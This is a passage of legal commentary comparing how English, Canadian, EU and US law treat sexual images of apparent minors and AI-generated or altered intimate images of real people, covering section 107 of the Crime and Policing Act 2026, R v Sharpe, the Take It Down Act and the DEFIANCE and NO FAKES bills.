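Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits possessing certain non-photographic images of children. It reuses the predominant-impression test and expressly covers imaginary children. But the prosecution must also prove three things that it does not have to prove for photographs or pseudo-photographs: that the image is pornographic, that it is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and that its content falls within a statutory list. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with five for possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution.

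### The dispute over adults who play children

Until 2026, these rules did not cover photographs of adults presented as children. For example, the 1978 Act did not apply to a film that presented a 19-year-old performer as a child.

Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led a review of pornography for the government, tried to close that gap. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a copy of the official record, contains her first attempt, from December 2025. She wanted the offence of taking or making an indecent photograph of a child to also cover "a person who appears to be or is implied to be a child", so either apparent or stated age could have been enough. A court could have considered how someone had described the picture, any sound, the story it belonged to, the setting, and the person's conduct and appearance.

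The amendment would have turned the 1978 Act's fact rule for photographs into an appearance rule, much like the American one of 1996, covering anyone who seemed to be under 18. It contained no defence for a performer who could prove she was an adult. The Act requires only that a picture be indecent and does not exempt films with a cinema certificate, so a serious drama in which a 20-year-old actor played a sexually active 17-year-old could have raised the same problem as the films that concerned the US Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition*.

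The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, declined to support Bertin's amendments at that stage, according to *Peers*, a report of the debate by The Christian Institute, a campaign group. Bertin reintroduced this amendment in March 2026. In the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), she argued that sites use the category "barely legal" to claim their content is lawful because the performers are over 18, while deliberately evoking childhood. Levitt replied that law enforcement feared the change would divert resources from existing work. Bertin disagreed, arguing that the police already have to investigate any material that may contain a child.

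Both of them made a valid point. Officers have to investigate a film whose performer might be 15. But they can currently close the case once they learn that she is 22, whereas under Bertin's amendment they would still have had a crime to pursue.

In the same debate, Levitt used the opposite argument to support a different offence. The government was banning pornography that portrays sex between close relatives, whatever the ages of the people shown. She said this ban would be simpler to enforce because it can be very difficult to prove that someone is actually a child. An appearance rule also spares prosecutors from having to prove age, but it creates many more cases, which worried the police.

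The Lords passed Bertin's amendment over the government's objection. Sky News' *Ban on step incest porn and barely legal content in government climbdown* attributed the government's subsequent climbdown to female MPs, who had threatened to rebel. According to the House of Commons Library (2026), the Commons was due to consider the Lords' 532 amendments to the bill on 14 April. On 16 April, Levitt told the Lords that the government could not accept Bertin's wording because it had to "protect the legislative regime that protects actual children from harm". Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that she offered a separate, narrower offence instead.

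Her reason only partly holds, because the 1978 Act has covered images of invented children as well as real ones since it began covering pseudo-photographs. Still, a separate offence has the clear advantage that a conviction under the 1978 Act for a photograph continues to mean the court found that it showed a real child.

Bertin accepted the substitute. In the exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she said it drew a firm line where content starts to replicate the dynamics and harm of child sexual abuse, and assured worried communities that it would not criminalise "benign fantasy".

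### What section 107 prohibits

Section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or publish a pornographic image if a reasonable person would think that it portrays sexual activity between two people in an explicit and realistic way, that both people are real, and that at least one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The reasonable person considers the image and any sound or information associated with it.

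As in a 2008 Act on extreme pornography, an image is "pornographic" if one can reasonably assume it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. This excludes most drama and all ordinary teaching material. The offence also requires two people engaged in the activity, so it does not cover a picture of one person alone. Bertin's version had neither limit.

Section 107 requires the people shown to seem real, but they need not be real. Levitt had explained a similar test in December, when she introduced an offence covering pornography that portrays strangulation. According to Parallel Parliament, she said that the offence can cover an AI-generated image, provided the people in it look real to a reasonable person. The same reasoning should apply to section 107, although she was not speaking about it.

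Under section 107, the reasonable person considers the accompanying information as well as the image when deciding whether the people shown are real, whereas the neighbouring offence about sex between relatives considers only the image. A prominent and believable label stating that a model generated the picture might therefore take it outside section 107. The label would not help under the 1978 Act if the predominant impression was that the figure was a child. It could help someone who had an image of generated figures who look like young adults playing children.

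The words "is, or is pretending to be, under 16" cover both apparent age and stated age. The test is what a reasonable person would think, so an adult who looks 15 can meet it without any costume, script or caption. An adult who looks 20 can meet it if the story presents her as 15. Only information that the accused has, or publishes with the image, counts, so someone who has only a video file does not become guilty because of a title that a website once gave it.

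Parliament then limited the use of stated age by excluding any pretence that would be "fanciful" if taken as a claim about the person's real age, so the pretence matters only where the person's appearance leaves it believable. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on the bill's compatibility with human rights, gives the example of an adult who dresses as a baby. The department also did not intend to cover somebody who is clearly an adult and whose only childlike feature is a school uniform, although the section itself does not mention uniforms. That intention is easy to apply to a 40-year-old, but a jury would have to decide whether a slight 19-year-old in the same uniform is "clearly" an adult.

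The age limit is 16, even though the 1978 Act protects everyone under 18. Levitt said the difference was deliberate, so that the offence would mirror the underlying offences against children offline. The age of consent in Britain is 16. The section therefore doesn't cover pornography in which an adult plays a 17-year-old, or much of what sites sell as "barely legal", a phrase which suggests that the performer has just turned 18. Sky News overstated the new offence's scope by describing it as a ban on that category. Levitt promised that further work to align online rules with those for DVDs would consider material suggesting that somebody is under 18, with a delivery plan due within six months of the bill becoming law.

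### The defence for adult participants

A person accused under section 107 can use facts to rebut the appearance only if they directly participated in the sexual activity shown. They must prove that they did, that the activity did not involve non-consensual harm, and that neither person was under 16. They may then keep the image. If they published it, they must also prove that they published it only to the other participant.

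Only the performer can rely on her real age under section 107. If the actress from the Puerto Rico case had looked under 16 to a reasonable viewer, a buyer of the DVD could have been guilty under that section, even though her documents would have cleared him under the 1978 Act. She could have kept her own copy but not sold it.

The accused can also prove that they had a legitimate reason for having the image, or that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. Someone who received it without asking has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. According to the memorandum, the accused carries the full burden of proving these defences, on the balance of probabilities. The US Supreme Court expressed concern about a burden of this kind in 2002, but the Home Office judged it proportionate and compatible with the right to a fair trial.

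Possession carries up to three years in prison and publication up to five. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution. Works that the British Board of Film Classification has certified are exempt, unless somebody has extracted a scene solely for sexual arousal.

The Act received Royal Assent in April 2026, and its provisions come into force on different dates (Dave, 2026, *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*). Section 107 did not come into force in April, and the official text marks it as prospective, with no starting date. Once in force, it will apply to files people already have, because possession continues for as long as they keep them. According to the memorandum, owners will have to delete such images before it takes effect, and the government will publicise this.

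### The evidence for section 107

The Home Office had to show that the offence served a legitimate aim under the European Convention and went no further than necessary. Its main argument is about morals. The offence covers only portrayals of acts that would be illegal if the person really were under 16, and the department thinks it is in the public interest to reinforce the message that such acts are crimes.

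The department also said that the images could normalise sex with children or encourage an interest in it, and that young viewers might fail to recognise abuse and so be less likely to report it. It "understood" that this material can be a gateway to images of actual abuse, and cited evidence that viewing such images can lead to offences against children. On whether pornography in which adults play children directly leads to such offences, it wrote that "there is limited evidence, but it is possible".

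The memorandum's empirical case is weak, as it fairly openly acknowledges. Most of its claims are only that something could or might happen. The better evidence concerns people who view images of real abuse, and it supports a ban on role-play only if the gateway claim is also true. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2002 because the connection to later crimes was too remote.

Under the Convention, the government may not need empirical evidence of harm, because European judges generally give states wide discretion on moral questions. The department concluded that the offence "directly addresses" the protection of morals and that there is "some evidence" that it also prevents crime. The Home Office contrasted its narrow offence with a Slovak ban on prisoners possessing any pornography, which the European Court of Human Rights had found indiscriminate. A challenge would therefore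 probably turn on proportionality, and the government's argument would rest largely on the exemptions. The participant defence, for example, lets couples keep their own recordings. The department said these were not the core harm and that it wanted to limit the mainstream spread of the material.

### Canada and *R v Sharpe*

Canada has had a broad appearance rule since 1993. Section 163.1 of its Criminal Code covers a visual representation of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 and is engaged in, or depicted as engaged in, explicit sexual activity. (The Code used the term "child pornography" until October 2025, when it changed to "child sexual abuse and exploitation material".)

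The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted those words in *R v Sharpe* (2001). John Robin Sharpe, charged with possessing photographs and his own stories, argued that the ban on possession violated his freedom of expression, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that "person" includes imaginary people, so the law covers drawings as well as photographs. It also held that "depicted" requires an objective test, which is whether a reasonable observer would perceive the person in the representation as being under 18, whatever its maker or owner intended.

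An adult performer can therefore fall within the Canadian rule, as another part of section 163.1 confirms. Someone accused of making or publishing an image can claim to have believed that the person was an adult only if they took all reasonable steps both to find out the person's age and to ensure that the image did not depict an adult as a minor.

The Canadian judges required less proof of harm than American judges did a year later. They held that Parliament needed a reasoned apprehension of harm, not scientific certainty. On that basis, they accepted that the material could fuel offenders' fantasies and help them groom children.

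They did find the ban too broad in two kinds of case, and the majority read in an exception for each. One protects written or visual material that the accused created alone and keeps solely for personal use, such as a diary or a drawing. The other protects a recording that the accused made or appears in, provided it shows lawful sexual activity, everyone shown consented, and the accused keeps it for private use. The exceptions cover making the material as well as possessing it, since otherwise a person could lawfully own a drawing and still go to prison for drawing it, which is almost exactly Anderegg's position in the United States.

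Both exceptions depend on facts, namely who made the image, who has it and, for recordings, whether the activity was lawful and consensual. Neither requires the performer to be over 18. The exception for recordings can even protect a 17-year-old's private video. The English participant defence in section 107 would also protect it, although the 1978 Act would still apply.

Image generators make the exception for solitary work harder to apply. It is unclear whether a person who types a description into a model that a company trained on millions of other people's pictures has created the result "alone". The majority reasoned that punishing private drawings and diaries comes close to punishing thought, and that the risk to children is small. This reasoning applies less well to a large collection of photorealistic images, because leaked copies could circulate as if they were photographs.

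### The European directive and the Budapest Convention

Two European instruments leave more of these choices to individual countries. Directive 2011/93 binds every EU member state except Denmark and sets minimum rules on sexual offences against children. It covers images of actual children, material that depicts "any person appearing to be a child" in sexually explicit conduct, and "realistic images" of a child. It defines a child as anyone under 18.

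The directive gives member states two options for taking the facts into account. Under one, a state may decide not to punish cases in which the person who appeared to be a child was in fact 18 or older at the time. This would protect the adult performer and, unlike section 107, could also protect her customers. But the choice belongs to legislatures, so a defendant cannot rely on this exemption in a country that has not adopted it.

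The other option concerns realistic images. A member state may exempt a person who produces and possesses them solely for private use, provided there is no risk that the images will spread and the person did not make them using pornographic material that shows a real child or someone who appears to be one. The EU wrote the condition on source material before text-to-image generators existed, and it raises the same issue about training data as Judge Lee's concurrence in *Anderegg*. If a developer trained a model partly on abuse images, a prosecutor could argue that every output used them, though a court might consider only what the user supplied. On the prosecutor's reading, few users could show that they qualify, because they do not know what the model was trained on.

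The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in February 2024, partly to make clear that the rules cover AI-generated material. National governments agreed their position in the Council that December. The European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025, and negotiations on a common text began the same month. The two options in the 2011 directive remain available until a new law replaces it.

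The Budapest Convention of 2001, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, has a wider membership that includes the United States, Canada and the UK. It uses nearly the same categories: an actual minor, "a person appearing to be a minor", and realistic images representing a minor. Its explanatory report mentions images generated entirely by computer. The report acknowledges that material in the last two categories may not harm a real child, but justifies including it by the risk that offenders will use it to seduce children.

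A country that joins the treaty may reserve the right not to apply either of the two appearance categories, in whole or in part. It may also opt out of the duty to criminalise possession. When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it agreed to apply the appearance categories only as far as its Constitution allows, and gave the distribution of obscene material as an example of what it could punish.

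### Which facts can rebut appearance

| Rule | If the person shown was really an adult | If the person shown does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| UK 1978 Act, photographs | No offence | Does not arise |
| UK 1978 Act, pseudo-photographs | No defence | No defence |
| UK 2009 Act, non-photographic images | No defence | No defence |
| UK section 107, not yet in force | A defence only for participants who keep the image or share it with each other | No defence if the people seem real |
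| Canada, section 163.1 | No general defence; an exception for private recordings of lawful activity | No general defence; an exception for work the accused made alone and keeps private |
| EU Directive 2011/93 | Each state may exempt the case | Each state may exempt private producers who used no prohibited material |
| Budapest Convention | Each state may exclude the category | Each state may exclude the category |

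US federal law gives both facts much more weight, because either can be a defence under section 2252A. No rule in the table gives every defendant a defence based on proof that no actual minor was used. A state could create one by using the Budapest reservation in full, if no other treaty or directive bound it.

The most important fact in an American case, whether software made the whole picture, is often irrelevant in an English one. A log file proving that it did could defeat the federal charge. In England, the log would prove only that the picture is a pseudo-photograph, and the jury would still decide how old the figure looks.

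## Real people in synthetic images: identity and consent

When a generated picture resembles a real adult, the legal questions are whether it depicts her and whether she agreed to it, and her age rarely matters.

Courts and platforms can test whether an image depicts a real person in two ways. Under a resemblance test, a picture is of a woman if people who know her would recognise her in it. Under an origin test, it is of her if its maker used her photograph or typed her name. Usually both tests lead to the same result. When a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an app that removes clothing, the output looks like her and comes from her picture. But a model can also generate a face that happens to look like hers, which meets only the resemblance test. A user can also alter her photograph until nobody would recognise her, and that image meets only the origin test.

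A woman who thinks a synthetic image depicts her can judge the resemblance from the picture alone. Proof of the image's origin is in the maker's prompts and files, which she seldom sees. But those files can settle disputes that viewers cannot, because many people look alike and face-matching software also makes mistakes.

### Look-alikes and sound-alikes

American judges used both tests decades before image generators existed, mostly in advertising cases. In the early 1980s, Christian Dior ran a magazine advertisement showing a fictional wedding. Several celebrities posed as guests, along with Barbara Reynolds, a secretary whom an agency supplied because she looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Onassis sued under a New York law that bars advertisers from using anyone's name, portrait or picture without written consent.

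*Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984) concerned an advertisement with a photograph of Reynolds, who resembled Jacqueline Onassis and had agreed to be photographed. The judge treated the photograph as a picture of Onassis because it conveyed her likeness. He blocked the advertisement but left Reynolds free to profit from the resemblance at parties, on television and in dramatic works.

A year later, in *Allen v. National Video*, a federal judge considered a video-rental advertisement that used a Woody Allen look-alike. She relied on the federal law against misleading advertising, so the issue was whether customers would think Allen was involved. The look-alike could keep working as long as the setting or a bold disclaimer made it completely clear that he was not Allen.

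Evidence of origin mattered more in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler's agent whether she would sing in a car commercial, and the agent refused. The agency then hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture, and the agency had a licence for the song. The Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is unlawful in California. Listeners had thought they were hearing Midler, and the agency's instructions showed that the resemblance was deliberate.

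The same court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had run an ad showing a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game-show board. Nobody could have mistaken it for Vanna White, the show's hostess, but the court allowed her to sue because the robot evoked her identity.

These rulings protected famous people from advertisers. A student whose classmates share a fake nude image with her face on it has no commercial identity to defend, so she needs a different kind of law. The reasoning about resemblance in *Onassis* applies fairly well to her case, but the disclaimer used as a remedy in *Allen* does not, because it can correct a false impression of endorsement while doing little about humiliation.

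### Digital forgeries in the Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online in certain circumstances. A digital forgery is an intimate image made or altered with software or other technology. The definition has a factual requirement, that the image shows an identifiable individual, and an appearance requirement, that a reasonable person viewing the image as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic one of that individual.

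Congress made lack of consent, the second fact, an element of the offence but left it out of the definition of "digital forgery". A realistic synthetic nude that a woman commissions of herself is therefore a digital forgery, but she can lawfully publish it.

The definition of "identifiable individual" is ambiguous. The person must appear "in whole or in part" in the picture, which suggests a test of origin, and her face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic must be displayed, which suggests a test of resemblance. Nobody appears, in the ordinary sense, in a picture that a model generated from text alone. A court that required origin would have to examine the user's prompt or the developer's training data. Resemblance is probably enough, because Congress expressly included images created with artificial intelligence, but that is an inference from the text.

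Where the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

- she did not consent to publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational, and the maximum sentence is two years. For authentic pictures, Congress replaced the consent element with a requirement that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody took or obtained the picture. That requirement would make little sense for a forgery, because the scene it shows never took place.

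The second element creates a problem for people who work in pornography. A defendant might argue that a forged scene reveals nothing new because the performer had already exposed her body commercially. The better answer is that the Act refers to "what is depicted", and she never performed the forged scene. If the defendant's argument were accepted, the Act would allow anyone to forge pictures of the people whose real pictures are easiest to find.

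The Act does not settle whether it covers a realistic nude of a real woman with the word "fake" written across it. A defendant would argue that a reasonable person viewing the picture "as a whole" would see the label and know it was not an authentic photograph. A prosecutor would answer that the test concerns the quality of the depiction, and that if a label were enough, any forger could escape liability by adding one. The prosecutor's reading fits the harm better, but courts sometimes resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A caption beneath the picture should help the defendant less than a mark across it, because a caption is easier to treat as separate from the image.

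A cartoon of a real woman fails the appearance test no matter how recognizable she is, even if her name is printed underneath. The robot in the Samsung advertisement would fail for the same reason. Congress left degrading drawings of real adults to other laws, such as those on harassment.

Suppose a user asks a model for an invented person and publishes the result, which closely resembles a nurse in Ohio whom the user has never heard of. Her friends recognise her, so the picture meets a resemblance test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), however, the law's requirement that publication be knowing typically means that the publisher must actually be aware of the nature of the material. The user did not know that the picture resembled a real person, but he would know if she wrote to him and he then posted it again. An origin test would leave her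 without a remedy in either case, because the user asked for an invented person.

The last case resembles *Onassis*, except that the images come from a generative model instead of a camera. A woman who looks like an actress agrees to let a company generate intimate videos from her photographs. The videos are made from images of the woman, who consented, but they may also count as depictions of the actress, who did not, because they resemble her. If the company uses the actress's name to sell them, a court has good reason to treat them as forgeries of her. If it uses the woman's own name and nothing else suggests the actress, a conviction would mean that whether the woman's consent to the use of her own face is enough depends on who else looks like her. *Onassis* avoided that result by limiting the ban to advertising. The Act has no such limit, so the outcome would depend heavily on what the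 company knew and intended.

The Act also doesn't prohibit making a forgery, only publishing one or threatening to publish one. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Act doesn't define "publish" either, so a court might decide that sending a picture to one person in a private message does not count.

### Altered images of real children

US law is much stricter about altered images of children. If somebody modifies a picture so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct, the result is child pornography under federal law, even if the body belongs to an adult. The Supreme Court left the legal status of such images undecided in 2002, so the appeals courts have had to work out what injury they cause.

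In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over an image that combined a known boy's face with another boy's naked body. *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) was a harder case because the defendant had put real girls' faces on adult women's bodies, so no child had taken part in anything sexual. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect the images, reasoning that the girls were recognisable and that the images put their reputations and emotional wellbeing at risk.

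The Eighth Circuit also upheld a conviction in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), but for a different reason. It declined to treat the image as automatically unprotected, because nobody had abused a child to make it. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the real girl whose face the defendant had used. The Fifth Circuit sided with the Second Circuit in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a case about a man who had used pictures of his grandchild.

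*Doe v. Boland* (2012) applied the injury theory to a defendant who had no wish to harm the children depicted. Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, wanted to show courts how hard it is to tell real abuse images from fakes, so he altered stock photographs of two young girls into sexual images and used them in court. The girls later sued, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each. Although Boland had shown the images only for his court work, the court held that making and showing them was harm enough. It added that he could have made his point with adults or virtual children.

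That remark distinguishes this case law from *Free Speech Coalition* and makes recognisability crucial. A child does not suffer this kind of injury if her photograph was one of millions in a model's training data and nobody could recognise her face in the output, though she may have other grounds for complaint.

Courts disagree about whether an image can injure a child while it is kept private. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), the New Hampshire Supreme Court reversed the convictions of a summer-camp photographer who possessed images that combined campers' faces with adult bodies. It held that the state could not punish mere possession when no child had taken part in the conduct shown. Federal appeals courts have generally upheld possession convictions for such images. Their argument is stronger than New Hampshire's when a copy is likely to get out, but weaker when the state can show only that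 the image exists.

### Creating and requesting images in England and Wales

The English offences apply at an earlier stage than the American one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent and without a reasonable belief that they consent. A second offence covers asking someone to create one. Both have been in force since February 2026 and add to an existing offence of sharing intimate images, real or fake.

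Prosecutors do not have to show that the maker shared the picture, planned to share it, or wanted to hurt anyone. A person who requests a picture can be guilty even if nobody ever makes it, and even if the person they asked is abroad. A defendant can try to prove a reasonable excuse. (The EU has gone after the tools as well, with a ban on nudification systems.)

Parliament based the definition almost entirely on appearance. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person, to show them in an intimate state, and to be of an adult. A cartoon therefore falls outside the English offence, as it does the American one. The requirement that the person appear to be an adult separates these offences from the law on pseudo-photographs of children. Because the test is apparent age, a realistic fake of a real 17-year-old who looks 20 can still fall under the adult offence.

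Consent and intention are still questions of fact. A user who asks for an invented person and gets an image that happens to look like a real woman has not intentionally created an image of her. Under English law, resemblance identifies the victim, but in practice prosecutors need evidence of the image's origin to secure a conviction, such as an uploaded photograph, a name in a prompt, or a message asking a friend to make an image of a particular colleague.

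### The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills

Two bills in the US Congress would let the person depicted sue. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, covers sexual and other intimate forgeries. It addresses two points that the Take It Down Act leaves open. An image counts as a forgery regardless of what a label, caption or setting implies about its authenticity, because, according to the bill's findings, labels do not reduce the harm. A person can also be identifiable from information displayed with the image, not only from her face, so a realistic image of a headless body with a woman's name beneath it could qualify.

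The DEFIANCE bill would also cover conduct before publication. A victim could sue someone who made a forgery intending to disclose it, or who solicited and received one. She could also sue over production alone if the maker knew or recklessly disregarded both that she had not consented and that making the forgery had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. She could claim $150,000 without proving her losses, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

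Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a tracker of politicians' positions, reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, supports the bill because it targets the people who make and spread forgeries rather than platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024 because platforms making good-faith efforts could face many lawsuits. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness answers most of her concern, but a platform that has received a complaint and left the picture up may no longer be able to claim it didn't know.

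The House had not voted on the bill by 2 December. Hilton, who said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, pressed for a vote in November (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*, 2026). Fight for the Future warned in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters would have to start again if the House adjourned in December without voting.

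The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, is closer to *Midler* than to the law on intimate images. It would give everyone, famous or not, a property right over "digital replicas" of their voice or appearance. The test is resemblance: a replica must be new, computer-generated, highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as the individual, but it need not be sexual. The right would last for at least ten years after the person's death. The bill exempts news, documentary, criticism, satire and parody, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

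Unlike the DEFIANCE bill, NO FAKES would create liability only for making a replica available to the public, or for supplying a product designed to copy specific people without permission. Someone who made a replica and kept it private would not be liable. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on 18 June. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill on deepfake lawsuits on 30 September. This was almost certainly NO FAKES, which she co-sponsors, because the Senate had already passed DEFIANCE.

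| Rule | What ties the image to her | Conduct covered | Effect of a "fake" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Face, likeness or another distinguishing feature | Publishing, or threatening to | Unsettled |
| English offences of 2025 | It appears to be a photograph or film of her | Creating, or requesting | No express rule |
| DEFIANCE bill | The same features as the Take It Down Act, or information shown with the image | Disclosing, some production and possession, soliciting and receiving | None |
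| NO FAKES bill | Readily identifiable appearance or voice | Making available to the public; supplying certain tools | No defence, in the version introduced in May |

### What counts as consent

Congress defined consent in the Take It Down Act as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" that is free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. Silence is not enough, and neither is agreement obtained by lying about where the picture would appear. Under the Act, a person who agrees to the creation of a picture, or sends it to someone, has not thereby consented to its publication. The DEFIANCE bill would also require the authorisation to be "competent", which should matter for people who were drunk or incapacitated.

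If the person depicted is a minor, consent is irrelevant, and prosecutors do not need to prove harm or show that the image is not a matter of public concern. They must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence rises to three years. The Act excludes anything that already counts as child pornography or falls under section 1466A, where sentences are far longer. For minors, the Act is therefore likely to be used mainly against forged nudes that are not sexually explicit enough for those laws, such as some of the pictures that pupils make of each other.

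Unlike the child pornography statute, the offence applies only when the person "is a minor". If an adult finds a fake nude made from her school photograph, and the picture is not explicit, she might therefore have to rely on the adult offence, which includes elements of consent and harm.

The Act does not mention withdrawal of consent. Suppose a woman agrees in January to let a website publish a generated nude of her and changes her mind in June. The January publication was lawful, and nothing in the Act makes it unlawful afterwards. If the site publishes the picture again in July, it arguably needs her consent, which she no longer gives. Her position is weaker if she only wants the original taken down, because the removal process covers pictures published "without the consent" of the person shown, and she consented to this one.

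NO FAKES approaches the same problem through commercial licensing. A living adult could license a replica for up to ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's licence could last up to five years, would end when the minor turned 18, and would need a court's approval. A replica made under a valid licence could stay in use on the licence's terms even after the licence expired. A signed licence would make consent much easier to prove, but also rather difficult to withdraw.

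Without a document, the person shown is usually the best witness to whether she consented. Her testimony that she never agreed should carry particular weight when the image is forged. A couple may honestly disagree about what they agreed for a real video, but hardly anyone authorises a forged nude without a message or contract showing it, so a publisher who has neither will struggle to cast doubt on her testimony. In England, prosecutors must also answer a defendant's claim that he reasonably believed she consented, which the lack of a record also makes less plausible.

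### Removal within 48 hours

A victim who wants a picture taken down need not wait for a prosecution. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to run a removal process under the Take It Down Act. The person shown, or someone she authorises, sends a written request. It must include:

- a signature;
- enough information to find the picture;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to confirm this;
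- contact details.

Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The Act doesn't displace state takedown laws, as the National Law Review noted, so some platforms have more than one set of duties.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and has put the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the agency invited people to report platforms that had not acted after 48 hours.

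The FTC has said that the removal duty covers both real and fake images. The Congressional Research Service was less certain in 2025, because the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal provisions deal separately with digital forgeries. A platform could argue that Congress meant to leave forgeries out of the removal duty. The argument is weak, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and excluding deepfakes from a removal process for deepfake victims would make little sense. Platforms could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields them from many claims over users' posts. Congress did not specify how that law interacts with the new duty.

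Critics object mainly to the incentives for platforms. A platform risks a fine if it wrongly leaves a picture up, but it is immune from claims over a wrongful removal if it acted in good faith on facts that made the picture look unlawful. Congress gave the person who posted the picture no procedure for challenging the removal and set no specific penalty for false requests. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse and supported making such abuse a federal crime, warned that people could easily misuse the removal process. Critics saw a sign of future misuse when President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill for himself because of how people treated him online.

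Supporters can point to limits on the duty. It covers only intimate pictures, so it doesn't apply to an unflattering clip of a politician's speech. Requests include a signature and contact details, and the law punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply" with valid requests, which leaves platforms some room to reject obviously abusive ones. Speed also matters more for intimate pictures than in most disputes about speech, since a picture can reach a whole school in an afternoon.

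This reply works well for political speech but less well for adult performers, because their lawful pictures are the sort that a false removal request can describe. A moderator can seldom check a signed complaint about a sex video, so the safe choice is to remove the video. A rival or a hostile former partner can exploit that.

The NO FAKES Act shows one way to reduce the problem. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the 2026 changes, including a new counter-notice procedure intended to protect free speech. Under the text introduced in May, if a platform removed an upload, the uploader could send a notarised objection. The platform could then restore the upload after at least 14 days unless the complainant sued. Anyone who knowingly lied in a notice or an objection would owe at least $25,000.

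A procedure like that would suit a disputed parody better than an intimate picture. An abuser could demand that the picture be restored, and the victim would have to sue or see it go back online. A penalty for knowingly false removal requests would not put honest victims in that position, though fear of it might discourage them from complaining. Congress could add such a penalty to the Take It Down Act without slowing removals.

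The removal process is also the part of the Act most open to constitutional challenge. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the federal crime shares several features with those laws. But the state laws had no comparable removal duty, so the rulings provide little evidence about whether the Act's removal duty would survive a challenge.

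### Records of performers' age and consent

Records made before publication would prevent many of these disputes. Section 2257 already requires records of a performer's age, but not proof that she consented to filming or distribution. If the San Juan actress had complained that the producer had broken a promise not to sell the film, age records would not have helped her.

Even the requirements to keep age records have constitutional limits. Checking the birth date of a performer who is visibly 50 does little to protect children. In 2020, the Third Circuit held that the government could not enforce the main requirements against several artists and producers who had sued, though it did not strike the law down for everyone.

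Requirements to keep consent records have come largely from sources such as payment networks and state law. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required the banks that connect pornography sites to its network to certify that the sites document the age and consent of the people shown. A 2025 North Carolina law requires such sites to obtain each person's written consent to both the sexual acts and the distribution, and to remove pictures when that person asks.

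British law has no equivalent of section 2257. Baroness Bertin's review of pornography recommended in 2025 that sites make sure every performer is a consenting adult, and a further review in 2026 covers such checks.

This kind of record is less reliable for altered images. In a face swap, the performer whose body appears may have shown her passport and signed a release for the original film, but the woman whose face replaced hers has done neither. A site that checks only the original paperwork will find nothing wrong. A useful record would have to show whether each person recognisable in the final picture agreed to the alteration.

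### When the performers' consent is no defence

Under all the laws above that protect adults, an image can look entirely consensual and still be unlawful because the person shown did not agree. Under English law on pornography that portrays rape, an image can be unlawful because it looks non-consensual, even if the people shown did agree. A 2008 Act prohibits possessing certain extreme pornographic images, and since 2015 it has covered explicit and realistic portrayals of rape and other non-consensual penetration. The offence applies only if the image is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and a reasonable person would think that the people shown are real.

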